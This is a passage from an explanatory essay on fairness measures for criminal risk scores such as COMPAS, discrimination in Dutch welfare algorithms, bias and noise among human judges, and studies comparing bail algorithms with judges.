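| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 300 |
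| Flagged but did not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The group with the higher base rate has more than twice the false positive rate, although a flag is equally reliable in both groups. Equalizing the false positive rates requires changing one of the other quantities. Chouldechova calculated that in Broward County, keeping the PPV equal while lowering Black defendants' false positive rate to the white level would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%. In at least some cases, she prefers to let the PPV differ a little, for example by using a different cutoff for each race. Separate cutoffs would treat two people with the same score differently because of race, which raises legal problems.

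Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result that does not depend on a cutoff. When two groups have different base rates, only a perfect predictor can be calibrated in both groups, give reoffenders the same average score in both, and do the same for people who do not reoffend. If a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate *p*. Let *y* be the average score of reoffenders and *x* that of everyone else. Then *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, so *x* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*). Two groups with different values of *p* can share the same *x* and *y* only if *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which is perfect prediction.

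All three conditions can therefore hold only if the base rates are equal or the tool never makes a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that even coming close to all three requires nearly equal base rates or a nearly perfect tool. The theorem also applies to human judges who estimate risk (their own racial disparities are a separate matter), so replacing the tool with a person would not avoid the conflict.

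Fogliato and colleagues tested some people's conclusion that the gap in error rates is a harmless by-product of different base rates. They supposed that white defendants in Broward reoffended as often as Black defendants but escaped arrest more often. About 12% of the white defendants, or roughly 290 people, would then have reoffended without being arrested. If COMPAS had flagged them as often as it flagged known white reoffenders, the white false positive rate would be about 16% instead of 23%, widening the gap with Black defendants. Even if COMPAS had flagged none of them, the white rate would be 29%, still well below the Black rate of 45%.

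Northpointe's defense could fail as well, because a flag might not mean the same thing for both groups. In the first version of this scenario, about 77% of flagged white defendants would truly be reoffenders, compared with 63% of flagged Black defendants. This hypothetical calculation assumes that the police caught every Black reoffender. Nobody knows how many reoffenders were never caught, but there are probably many. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. The base rates that people put into the impossibility result are therefore uncertain, even though the result itself is mathematically proven.

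### Which measure answers which complaint

Each measure of fairness answers a different complaint that a defendant might make.

| Complaint | Measure that answers it | Who defends it |
|---|---|---|
| "I would have stayed out of trouble, and people like that get flagged more often in my group." | Equal false positive rates | ProPublica |
| "My score means a lower risk than the same score in another group." | Calibration, or equal PPV | Northpointe, Flores and colleagues |
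| "The court released someone riskier than me." | The same risk threshold for everyone, with the best available estimates | Corbett-Davies and Goel |
| "Courts flag my group more often." | Equal shares flagged (statistical parity) | Few people in criminal justice |

Chouldechova shows how unequal false positive rates could lead to unequal sentences. Suppose flagged defendants get 24 months in prison and others get 12. Among those who would not reoffend, the average racial gap in sentences is the 12-month difference multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. At the Broward rates, Black defendants in this group would serve about two and a half months more on average than their white counterparts. This harm occurs even if the flag is equally reliable for both races.

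Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that a false positive rate is a poor guide to whether anyone was treated unfairly, because it depends on who else is in the group. Suppose police begin arresting many Black people for minor drug offenses, and courts release them all because their risk of violence is low. The number of Black defendants wrongly detained stays the same, but the number who do not reoffend rises, so the false positive rate falls even though the arrests hurt Black people.

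They also calculated the detention thresholds that would equalize false positive rates for violence in Broward. If the right threshold were a 25% risk, the court would have to detain white defendants at 17% and Black defendants only at 31%. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, but only this order fits its argument.) The court would then jail some white defendants whose risk it had decided to tolerate. If most victims live in the same community as the offender, releasing higher-risk Black defendants would mainly harm Black communities.

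Calibration also has a serious weakness, because a calibrated score can still discriminate. A bank that wanted to avoid lending to Black applicants could predict default from zip code alone, ignoring applicants' incomes and credit histories. If Black and white applicants from the same zip code defaulted equally often, the scores would be calibrated, but the bank would refuse reliable Black borrowers who live in poor areas. Illegal redlining worked in a similar way. A careless designer could produce the same effect by leaving out useful inputs, so an auditor has to check which useful inputs were left out as well as whether the scores are calibrated.

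The argument for a single threshold seems a convincing reason not to force false positive rates to be equal. But it depends on accurate estimates of each person's risk, which arrest data for minor crimes may not provide. It also holds only if wrongful detention is equally harmful whoever is detained, which Corbett-Davies and Goel accept may be false. So large differences in error rates are still a good reason to investigate a tool, even if they don't prove that it is unfair.

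Most published evidence concerns whether tools predict equally well for different groups. Desmarais and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of pretrial tools and found that accuracy was generally similar across racial and ethnic groups, but three of the studies found lower accuracy for defendants of color. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi caution that studies reporting error rates might have led to a different conclusion.

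### Two Dutch welfare systems

Discrimination was much easier to find in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In 2013, the tax authorities introduced a system to detect incorrect and possibly fraudulent claims. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the system used nationality as a risk factor and gave higher scores to people who were not Dutch. Officials suspended the benefits of parents the system selected and subjected them to hostile investigations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused over six years, most of them migrants or children of migrants. Families fell into debt, and the government resigned in 2021.

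Officials made those accusations and set the rules that turned them into debts, so the score was only one cause of the harm. But in this case removing an input was an obvious first step.

Amsterdam's welfare department tried to learn from such failures when it began designing Smart Check in 2019. The model would replace the caseworkers who decide which welfare applications to send to investigators. It used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. The designers left out sex, age and nationality, and tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes. The city consulted experts, published its methods and had the model tested for bias. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates still opposed the project, arguing that it was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

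The first test used real applications from 2021 and 2022, which investigators rechecked without consequences for the applicants. Smart Check was biased against migrants even though its inputs did not identify them as migrants. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained results for the original model that show how much a finding of bias depends on the measure used.

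| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth. The figures imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants were worth investigating according to the city's labels, so this is the same conflict as with COMPAS. The city chose to equalize the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

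The city reweighted the training data. Among applicants whom past investigators had considered worth investigating, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse among the other applicants. This removed most of the gap by nationality in testing but increased the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city stated in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. It could make that comparison because it had also tested its caseworkers, who tended to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals more often than men and non-Dutch nationals.

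Then Smart Check screened all incoming applications from June to August 2023. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with problems. The city stopped the project in November 2023.

Nobody has fully explained the reversal. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population, so the model may have been poorly suited to ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold could have fixed the excess false alarms, but finds the new bias harder to explain. Its analysis relies on totals from the city, which could not exactly reproduce some of its own results. At least in this case, passing a bias test before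 launch was poor evidence that the model would be fair in use, and the city discovered the new bias only because it kept measuring for bias after launch.

### What a person has to prove

A defendant who claims that a score discriminated against him under the US Constitution's equal protection clause must show that officials acted with a "discriminatory purpose", as the Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976). It is not enough to show that the score produced worse results for his racial group.

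Some statutes, mainly on employment and housing, are more favorable to claimants. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black workers. The Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with doing the job well and ruled the policy illegal, whatever the company's motive. If the diploma had been necessary for the work, the policy would have been lawful despite the disparity.

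If the *Griggs* standard applied to sentencing, a Black defendant in Broward County could begin by showing that COMPAS flagged 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white ones. The state would have to justify the disparity, probably by arguing that a flag is about equally reliable for both races. The defense could answer that arrests are a poor measure of crime, or that a score that predicts only violence would do less harm. Statistics can help to settle these disputes.

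Statistical evidence of a racial disparity may not prove intent in court, as *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) shows. Georgia had sentenced Warren McCleskey, a Black man, to death for killing a white police officer. His lawyers relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases by David Baldus and colleagues. It found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high if the victim was white, after adjusting for dozens of other facts. The Supreme Court assumed that the study was valid but ruled against McCleskey by five votes to four. He had to prove that the decision-makers in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose, and a pattern across Georgia was not enough to prove that. The Court also required exceptionally clear proof before it would infer an abuse of discretion, because criminal justice depends on discretion. California's Racial Justice Act now lets defendants bring some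 claims without proving intent.

A risk score makes intent even harder to prove. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court said that discriminatory intent requires a lawmaker to have chosen a policy "because of" its harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. A designer who includes past arrests because they predict future arrests, while knowing that this will raise Black defendants' scores, has acted in spite of the harm. Using race as an input would be suspect from the start, even if it made the score more accurate. American constitutional law is therefore best suited to systems like the Dutch childcare one, where a protected trait is written into the design, and poorly suited to systems like Smart Check.

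European human rights law gives statistics more weight. In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), Roma families used school figures to show that the authorities disproportionately placed their children in special schools for pupils with learning difficulties. The European Court of Human Rights held that the figures were enough to create a presumption of discrimination, without proof of intent. The government then had to justify the difference in treatment and failed to.

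## Bias and inconsistency in human judges

Judges who work without risk scores can also discriminate, and they can disagree about the same defendant. Suppose three judges would sentence the 23-year-old burglar to 6, 12 and 18 months. That spread is noise, meaning unwanted variation between decisions in similar cases. If all three would add two months for a Black burglar with the same record, that is bias. Correcting one of these problems may not correct the other.

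Vignette experiments give many judges the same written case, but the judges know that nobody will go to prison. Observational studies compare real decisions and adjust for recorded differences between cases, so they can be wrong when the records leave out something important. The most convincing studies use courts that assign cases to judges at random, or nearly so. Each judge then gets a similar mix of defendants, so large differences in average outcomes must come from the judges.

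### One case, many sentences

*Noise in judicial decision-making* (Uhl and Pickett, 2025) examines the sentences chosen by 232 candidates in Poland's exam for early-career judges. The candidates had six and a half hours to read the same court file of over 100 pages, choose a sentence and justify it at length. They had a strong reason to take the task seriously because the result affects their careers. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, 54% chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. The prison terms ranged from a few months to several years.

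Experienced judges may not be much more consistent than exam candidates. Englich (2006) reports in *Blind or Biased* that experienced German judges who read the same shoplifting case reached decisions ranging from acquittal to 15 months in prison. In a rape case, their decisions ranged from acquittal to five and a half years.

Random assignment reveals similar differences in real cases. In New York City, a rotating schedule determines which judge decides on bail, and defendants can hardly predict who it will be. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) covers 595,186 cases and 268 judges from 2008 to 2013. If a judge's release rate in her other cases was 10 percentage points higher than her colleagues' rate, a defendant who came before her was about 10 points more likely to be released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies that found extreme differences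 between asylum judges despite random assignment.

Comparing judges' average rates misses some of their disagreement, because two judges who each release 70% of defendants may release different people. Copus and Hübert (2025), in *Measuring how much judges matter for case outcomes*, used machine learning to find this kind of disagreement in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. They estimate that at least 38% of its cases could have come out differently with another panel of judges.

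Some of this disagreement comes from differences in values. Bail judges who agree about the risk may differ on how much needless detention is acceptable to prevent a crime. But the defendant's result still depends on which judge was working that day.

### What sentencing guidelines changed

The federal sentencing guidelines, in force since 1987, were meant to reduce differences between judges' sentences in similar cases. The guidelines combine the seriousness of the offense with the defendant's criminal history to produce a range of months. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) estimated that the expected gap between two typical judges' average sentences for comparable cases fell from 17% (4.9 months) just before the guidelines to 11% (3.9 months) in the years after.

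In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. Judges must still calculate the range but may sentence outside it. Crystal Yang found in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014) that differences between judges roughly doubled after the ruling. Binding guidelines therefore seem to reduce noise substantially without removing it.

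Sentencing guidelines can make unequal results more consistent. *Federal Criminal Sentencing*, a RAND analysis of over half a million sentences from 2006 to 2020, found that Black defendants' sentences averaged about 19 months longer than white defendants'. Demographic factors and elements of the guidelines accounted for nearly 17 of those months, so judges who followed the guidelines exactly could reproduce much of the gap. As with risk scores, whether that would be unfair depends partly on how much criminal history reflects policing.

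### Race and sex in federal sentences

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Demographic Differences in Federal Sentencing* (2023) covers 309,411 people sentenced in fiscal years 2017 to 2021. Its statistical model adjusts for factors including the guideline range, type of offense, criminal history, violence, weapons, mandatory minimum sentences, guilty pleas, age, education and citizenship. Demographic differences in sentencing remained after these adjustments.

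| Comparison | All sentences | Chance of probation only | Prison term, if imprisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men and white men | 13.4% longer | 23.4% less likely | 4.7% longer |
| Hispanic men and white men | 11.2% longer | 26.6% less likely | 1.9% longer |
| Black women and white women | No significant difference | 11.2% less likely | No significant difference |
| Hispanic women and white women | 27.8% longer | 29.7% less likely | 5.9% shorter |
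| Women and men | 29.2% shorter | 39.6% more likely | 11.3% shorter |

Most of the racial gap among men comes from the choice between probation and prison. Only about 6% of sentences were probation, but they strongly affect the first column because the Commission counts them as zero months. This is why Hispanic women had longer sentences than white women overall but shorter prison terms. Black men's prison terms were 6.8% longer than white men's among those sentenced to 18 months or less, but about 1% shorter among those sentenced to more than five years.

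In its previous report, the Commission put the overall gap between Black and white men at 19.1%. It has since changed its model, so the lower figure in the new report doesn't show that the gap shrank by a third.

The new figures could overstate discrimination by judges because the Commission lacks data on some of the defendants' circumstances that a judge may lawfully consider. They could also understate it because the model adjusts for whether the judge went below the guideline range, and that choice could itself involve discrimination. The Equal Justice Initiative's *Sentencing Commission Finds Black Men Receive Longer Sentences Than White Men* reports that, in the previous study, Black men were 21.2% less likely than white men to get a reduction that the prosecution had not requested. Adjusting for such reductions hides part of the difference in treatment.

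The model also takes the charge as given, so it would miss discrimination by a prosecutor who chose a charge with a mandatory minimum. The Commission does not try to explain the gaps and urges caution in using them. The gaps are good evidence that outcomes differ after many adjustments, but much weaker evidence of how far judges discriminate. Women's lower risk of reoffending might be a lawful reason for part of the gap between women and men.

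### Separating discrimination from risk in New York

Arnold and colleagues addressed this problem more directly by comparing white and Black defendants who would have behaved the same way if released. New York judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants, but this gap would exaggerate discrimination if Black defendants were more likely to miss court or be arrested again. Adjusting for criminal records, on the other hand, could hide discrimination, because a judge who relies heavily on records shaped by unequal policing may treat equally risky people differently.

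Nobody can observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, but randomly assigning cases to judges helps estimate it. If a judge released everyone, the share of her defendants who missed court or were arrested again would show the average risk of all defendants, because her cases are a random sample. No judge released everyone, but some came close. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the defendants that judge released, then extended the curve to a release rate of 100%. They estimated an average risk of 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants.

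The table applies these estimates to the study's overall release and misconduct rates, for 1,000 defendants of each race. "Misconduct" means missing court or being arrested again.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 767 | 695 |
| Released, then misconduct | 204 | 231 |
| Released, no misconduct | 563 | 464 |
| Would commit misconduct if everyone were released (estimate) | 346 | 436 |
| Would not (estimate) | 654 | 564 |
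| Release rate among those who would not | 86% | 82% |
| Release rate among those who would | 59% | 53% |

Arnold and colleagues found that judges released Black defendants at a lower rate than white defendants, a gap of 6.8 percentage points after adjusting for courtroom and time. Differences in risk explained 2.6 points of the gap, and the other 4.2 points, or 62%, remained between defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Black defendants had a lower release rate both among those who would commit misconduct if released and among those who would not. About 87% of judges released white defendants at a higher rate than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

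The main weakness is that the method has to extend the curve beyond the data. Two other ways of extending it raised the unexplained share from 62% to 79%. The disparity would disappear only if Black defendants' average risk were about 51.6%, far above the estimate. If biased policing inflated the estimate of Black defendants' risk, the true disparity would be larger.

The result does not prove that judges intended to discriminate. A further model suggests that both racial bias and statistical discrimination contributed. Racial bias includes hostile preferences and false stereotypes. Statistical discrimination means using accurate information about a group to judge an individual, which bail judges are not allowed to do even if race helps to predict misconduct.

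This evidence is stronger than the Commission's because it does not require a complete list of what the judges knew. But the method is hard to apply to sentencing, where equally risky defendants may deserve very different sentences.

### Dice, sequences and meal breaks

Other experiments test whether facts irrelevant to the case affect judges. Anchoring is the tendency for a number that someone has just considered to pull their own estimate toward it. In the best-known legal example, German participants read about a woman caught stealing from a supermarket for the twelfth time, then rolled dice to determine the sentence the prosecutor demanded. The dice were loaded so that the demand was always three or nine months on probation. Each participant wrote down the number, decided whether it was too low, too high or about right, and chose a sentence.

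In Englich, Mussweiler and Strack's *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), participants who rolled a three gave sentences of about five months on average, while those who rolled a nine gave about eight. Yet 79% had said the dice were irrelevant to their decision. Englich explains that these participants were junior lawyers with some courtroom experience, although popular accounts often describe them as judges. Judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years of experience took part in a similar experiment without dice. The researchers told them that the sentencing demand was random, but it still affected their sentences.

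Experienced trial judges also took part in an earlier experiment, in which a computer science student played the prosecutor. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, reports that judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost eight months longer than judges who considered a demand of 12 months. Because the researchers assigned the demands at random, the number must have caused the difference. The size of the effect in a real trial is less certain, since judges there have more information and more at stake. German court records also show that sentences follow prosecutors' demands, but this is weaker evidence of anchoring because prosecutors ask for longer sentences in serious cases.

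Asylum courts show a smaller effect in real decisions. They assign cases to judges at random, and each judge generally hears the oldest case first, so a judge's last decision should not help predict her next after allowing for her general leniency. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2014) found that judges were more likely to deny asylum after granting it, and vice versa. KANW (2015) puts the number of rulings at 150,000. The paper attributes the pattern to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of similar results makes the opposite result more likely.

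Chen and colleagues estimate that this changed up to 2% of decisions. For a judge who grants half of all applications, a 2% rate means that an applicant's chances are four percentage points lower after a grant than after a denial. The effect was stronger after two similar decisions in a row and weaker among experienced judges. The researchers could not fully rule out that a strong case makes the next one look weak by comparison, but under either explanation the judge is influenced by the previous applicant's case, which should not matter.

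Football results may also slightly affect judges' decisions. Chen and Loecher (2019), in *Mood and the Malleability of Moral Reasoning*, examined 1.5 million decisions over three decades. On the day after a city's professional team lost, immigration judges denied an additional 1.4% of asylum petitions and federal judges gave 0.6% longer prison sentences. A football result is unrelated to the strength of the next day's cases, so the design is good. But researchers could test many such events, and a few would appear to matter by chance.

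The most famous finding in this field, from a 2011 study of Israeli parole decisions by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, rests on weaker evidence. Columbia Business School's *How Extraneous Factors Impact Judicial Decisionmaking* (2011) describes more than 1,000 decisions by eight judges over 50 days. Prisoners' success rate fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero at the end, then returned to 65% after a food break. The researchers suggested mental fatigue as a possible cause, but many people have since cited the study as proof that hungry judges are harsh.

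Unlike the asylum cases, the parole cases were not heard in random order. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed lawyers, prison staff and a parole judge, and learned that the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break and that prisoners without lawyers usually went last. Those prisoners succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with lawyers. That difference cannot by itself explain why the success rate fell to almost zero by the end of a session, because even if only prisoners without lawyers were heard then, about 15% should succeed.

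*The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) used simulations to test another explanation. Favorable rulings take longer than refusals. If a judge avoids starting a long case just before lunch, the last cases in a session will mostly be quick refusals, even if she is not tired. Hunger may still have some effect, but these data cannot show how large it is.

### What appeals, reasons, guidelines and training catch

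Appeals can correct a miscalculated guideline range or a sentence above the legal maximum. They are much worse at detecting bias and noise, which are usually visible only across many cases. A defendant may lose even with strong evidence of a pattern, as *McCleskey v. Kemp* showed. Judges also have wide legal ranges, so two very different sentences for the same crime can both survive an appeal. The Ninth Circuit results suggest that appeals add noise too, because the outcome depends partly on which judges hear the case.

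Requiring judges to give reasons exposes factual mistakes and openly unlawful grounds, and gives the defendant something to contest. But the reasons may not reveal what influenced the judge. The Polish candidates all explained their sentences at length and still disagreed widely. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a bail experiment in which participants had many relevant facts, but a rule using only two factors best matched the decisions of about three-quarters of them. In an experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, federal judges' decisions depended on irrelevant facts about the defendant that their written reasons did not mention.

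Guidelines give judges a common starting point, which reduces some of the noise that appeals miss. They do little to correct bias in the facts used to calculate the range, and they cannot stop prosecutors from charging similar people differently. Judges may also still have to choose between probation and a short prison term, the decision in which the Commission found the largest racial gaps.

Experience did not reliably reduce bias in these studies. Experienced asylum judges were less affected by their previous decision. In the German experiments, however, experienced judges were as susceptible to anchoring as junior lawyers and more certain of their answers. In New York, newly appointed bail judges' decisions showed smaller racial disparities than those of their colleagues. None of the studies tested a training course.

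Judges may be inconsistent partly because they rarely see how others would decide the same case. Uhl calls this the "illusion of agreement", in which the harshest judge in a district may assume that the others are just as harsh. Courts could tell judges how they compare. This would probably be informative, since New York judges with large racial disparities in their earlier cases tended to have them later as well. Arnold and colleagues simulated a stronger remedy, setting release quotas by race for the most discriminatory judges. The simulated quotas reduced the average disparity by 36%, but a court that adopted them would have to defend using race to decide whom to release.

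## Do algorithms judge risk better than human judges?

The flaws of human judges do not show that an algorithm would do better. An algorithm probably would have done better than the judges in New York City's bail courts, at least at predicting who would miss a court date. Results are mixed for the simple scores that courts actually use, and there is very little evidence about sentencing.

### Why the comparison is hard

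To compare a judge with an algorithm, researchers would need to know what every defendant would do if released. Court records show this only for defendants whom judges released, a limitation known as the selective labels problem.

Suppose the files of 100 defendants show the same age, charge and record. The judge talks to all of them, jails the 30 who worry her most and releases the other 70, of whom 14 (20%) miss court. A researcher who has only the files might assume that 20% of the jailed defendants, or 6 people, would have missed court too. If the judge had good reasons to worry, the true number could be 18. A simulation that released all 30 would then undercount missed court dates by 12 and make the algorithm look better than it is. An algorithm trained on the 70 released defendants would also underestimate the risk for this type of file, putting it at 20% when the true figure would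 be 32%.

The size of the error depends on what the judge saw that is not in the file. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give a gang tattoo and an expression of remorse as examples. Such details may help a judge predict or may only distract her, and it is hard to tell which from court records. In *Bayesian Sensitivity Analysis for Offline Policy Evaluation*, Jung, Shroff and colleagues treat this as a general obstacle to evaluating an algorithm before anyone uses it, because past data seldom show directly what would have happened if its recommendations had been followed.

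Judges have aims besides preventing missed court dates and crime. A judge may estimate the risk correctly and still release a risky defendant so that the defendant can keep his job. A researcher who counts every such release as a bad prediction will underrate the judge, an error economists call the omitted payoff problem.

### The New York bail study

Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues published the best-known comparison of algorithms and judges in 2018. They chose bail because it reduces the omitted payoff problem. New York law let judges consider only what a defendant might do before trial, mainly whether he would return to court.

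The data initially covered all 1,460,462 arrests in the city from November 2008 to November 2013. Excluding cases that never needed a release decision, such as those that ended at the first hearing, left 758,027. The researchers trained a predictor on the records, using many decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

They then used the differences between lenient and strict judges to get around the selective labels problem. Cases were assigned to judges almost at random, so both kinds of judge had similar defendants. In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 850 of 1,000 defendants, and 150 of them miss court. A strict judge releases 750 of 1,000, and 128 miss court. The algorithm then picks the 100 riskiest people among the lenient judge's 850. If 40 of those 100 missed court, jailing all 100 would have left 750 people free and 110 missed court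 dates, 18 fewer than under the strict judge at the same jailing rate. This comparison doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved, because the lenient judge released all 850 and the records show who missed court.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the additional people whom the real strict judges jailed came from the whole range of predicted risk, not just from the next-riskiest defendants.

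A complete comparison is harder because an algorithm would also recommend releasing some people whom even the most lenient judges jailed. The researchers had to assume what these people would have done if released, and they repeated the simulation with different assumptions about what the judges might have known. "Crime" in these simulations mostly means missing court. The largest simulated gains were either a 24.7% cut in crime with the same number of people in jail or a 41.9% cut in jailing with the same amount of crime, but not both. If 27 of every 100 defendants were in jail, the second option would reduce that to about 16.

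Judges tended to err by releasing high-risk people whose current charge was minor and treating low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. The researchers also trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behavior. Following that model would have led to less crime than the judges' actual decisions did. This is probably because the model captured the judges' usual policy, and their inconsistent departures from it did more harm than good on average.

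A release rule could achieve these gains with smaller racial disparities than the judges had produced, but a court would still have to choose that rule over ones that ignore the disparity.

No court used the algorithm to decide whom to release or jail, so the study cannot show how judges would have responded to its advice or whether prosecutors would have charged people differently. The algorithm was also a machine-learned predictor more complex than the PSA. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the PSA's recommendations alone would have been harsher and less accurate than the judges' own decisions.

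### Which judges make mistakes, and about whom

Rambachan (2022) points out in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* that pooling all of New York's judges requires strong assumptions, namely that they all have the same preferences, apply them to every type of defendant and are equally good at noticing things outside the file. Rambachan instead tested judges one at a time, asking whether any preferences and any private information could explain a judge's decisions.

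The test needs a limit on how risky the jailed defendants could have been, which again comes from lenient judges' decisions. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants of a certain type, and 18 miss court. Even if all 10 jailed defendants would have missed court too, the total is at most 28. A stricter judge gets 100 similar defendants, releases 60 and sees 12 of them miss court. At most 16 (28 minus 12) of the 40 she jailed would have missed court, or 40%. If she also releases a second type of defendant who misses court 45% of the time, she is ranking defendants' risk wrongly. A judge with a consistent risk cutoff, wherever she sets it, jails people above it and releases people below it, so the people she releases cannot be riskier on average than the people she jails.

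This conclusion fails if the judge deliberately applies different cutoffs to the two types. Rambachan proved that if every recorded fact could affect a judge's preferences, no pattern of decisions would count as a mistake. A researcher using the test therefore has to specify which facts, such as race and age, may affect the judge's preferences directly, and assume that the others matter only as evidence of risk.

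Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied the test to the 25 judges with the most cases, who had decided 243,118 in total. Five judges (20%) failed when race and age were allowed to affect preferences, and eight (32%) failed when race and whether the charge was a felony were allowed to instead. These counts are corrected for the chance that some of the 25 judges would fail by luck, and without the correction about half failed.

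The 20% is a minimum, because a judge passes if any private information could explain her choices. But it is a share of 25 busy judges, not the whole bench, and a failure could still reflect an unusual preference. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances missing from the data. If these made defendants more likely to miss court and judges more reluctant to jail them, a sensible judge could fail the test.

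The judges who failed the test treated the safest and riskiest defendants too similarly. Their clearest errors all involved people in the bottom or top fifth of predicted risk, and most involved Black defendants. Every judge's decisions about defendants in the middle of the range passed.

An algorithm may be more useful for replacing some of a judge's decisions than all of them. Rambachan simulated automating only the decisions about defendants with the highest and lowest predicted risk, for judges who had made mistakes in those cases. The results were at least as good as the judges' own, and up to 20% better on a measure that combines missed court dates with needless detention. Replacing these judges completely could make results up to 25% worse, depending on how much weight needless detention gets. New York changed its bail law in 2019, so these numbers may not describe its courts today.

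### Laypeople against COMPAS

In laboratory studies, researchers avoid the selective labels problem by using only defendants whose later records are known. They also ask participants for a prediction instead of a decision, so aims other than predicting risk don't affect the answers. The weakness of these studies is that the participants are usually members of the public who read a few lines about each defendant.

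*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared COMPAS with 400 people recruited online. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, with facts such as sex, age, current charge and earlier offenses, and predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. Participants were right 62% of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time. A formula with only two inputs also nearly matched COMPAS, which has 137. This is a good reason to doubt that COMPAS's complexity makes it much more accurate, but it is a weak argument against statistical prediction, because the two-input formula is itself an algorithm.

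Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got almost the same result. Dressel and Farid had told participants after every answer whether it was right. Lin and colleagues then withheld this feedback from some participants, chosen at random. They also asked participants to predict violent arrests, which are much rarer. The table shows the share of correct predictions for Broward defendants.

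| | Any new arrest (base rate 48%) | New violent arrest (base rate 11%) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| Participants without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| The researchers' own statistical model | 68% | 89% |
| Predicting that nobody will be arrested | 52% | 89% |

Without feedback, participants greatly overestimated the risk of violence, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them the base rate. The 2026 article *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* describes the same error in everyday thinking, where people assume that someone who was recently violent will probably be violent again, although most are not. Feedback gradually corrected the participants' estimates, but judges seldom find out what happened to the people they sentenced or released.

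COMPAS's 89% is not impressive either, because anyone could match it by answering "no" every time, as the last row of the table shows. Lin and colleagues therefore also examined how well people and algorithms ranked defendants, using records from the LSI-R, an older tool related to the LS/CMI. One set covered 1,954 people on probation, 9% of whom went back to prison or jail. Some participants read about ten more risk factors, such as work history and drug use. The half of the group that these participants rated riskiest contained 58% of those who were locked up again, compared with the 50% expected from picking at random. The half rated riskiest by the LSI-R contained 74%, and the half rated riskiest by the researchers' statistical model contained 80%. Participants did about as well with the longer descriptions as with the short ones, so the extra facts did not confuse them, but the model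 made better use of those facts.

The two studies therefore disagree less about the data than about what to conclude from them. Dressel and Farid tested people in nearly ideal conditions, with a few relevant facts, immediate feedback and an outcome that occurred about half the time. Judges usually work without these advantages. Even the harder version was easier than a real case in one respect, because all the information was relevant, while a court file also contains much that is irrelevant. But participants never met the defendants, so the experiments cannot show what a good judge might learn in person. Lin and colleagues also cite several studies in which risk tools predicted better than judges or correctional officers, and a review of 41 studies that found statistical methods better across many kinds of prediction. I don't expect a typical judge to predict rearrest better than a well-built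 tool, though the Dane County result is a reason not to assume the same of every tool.

### "Humans are biased too"

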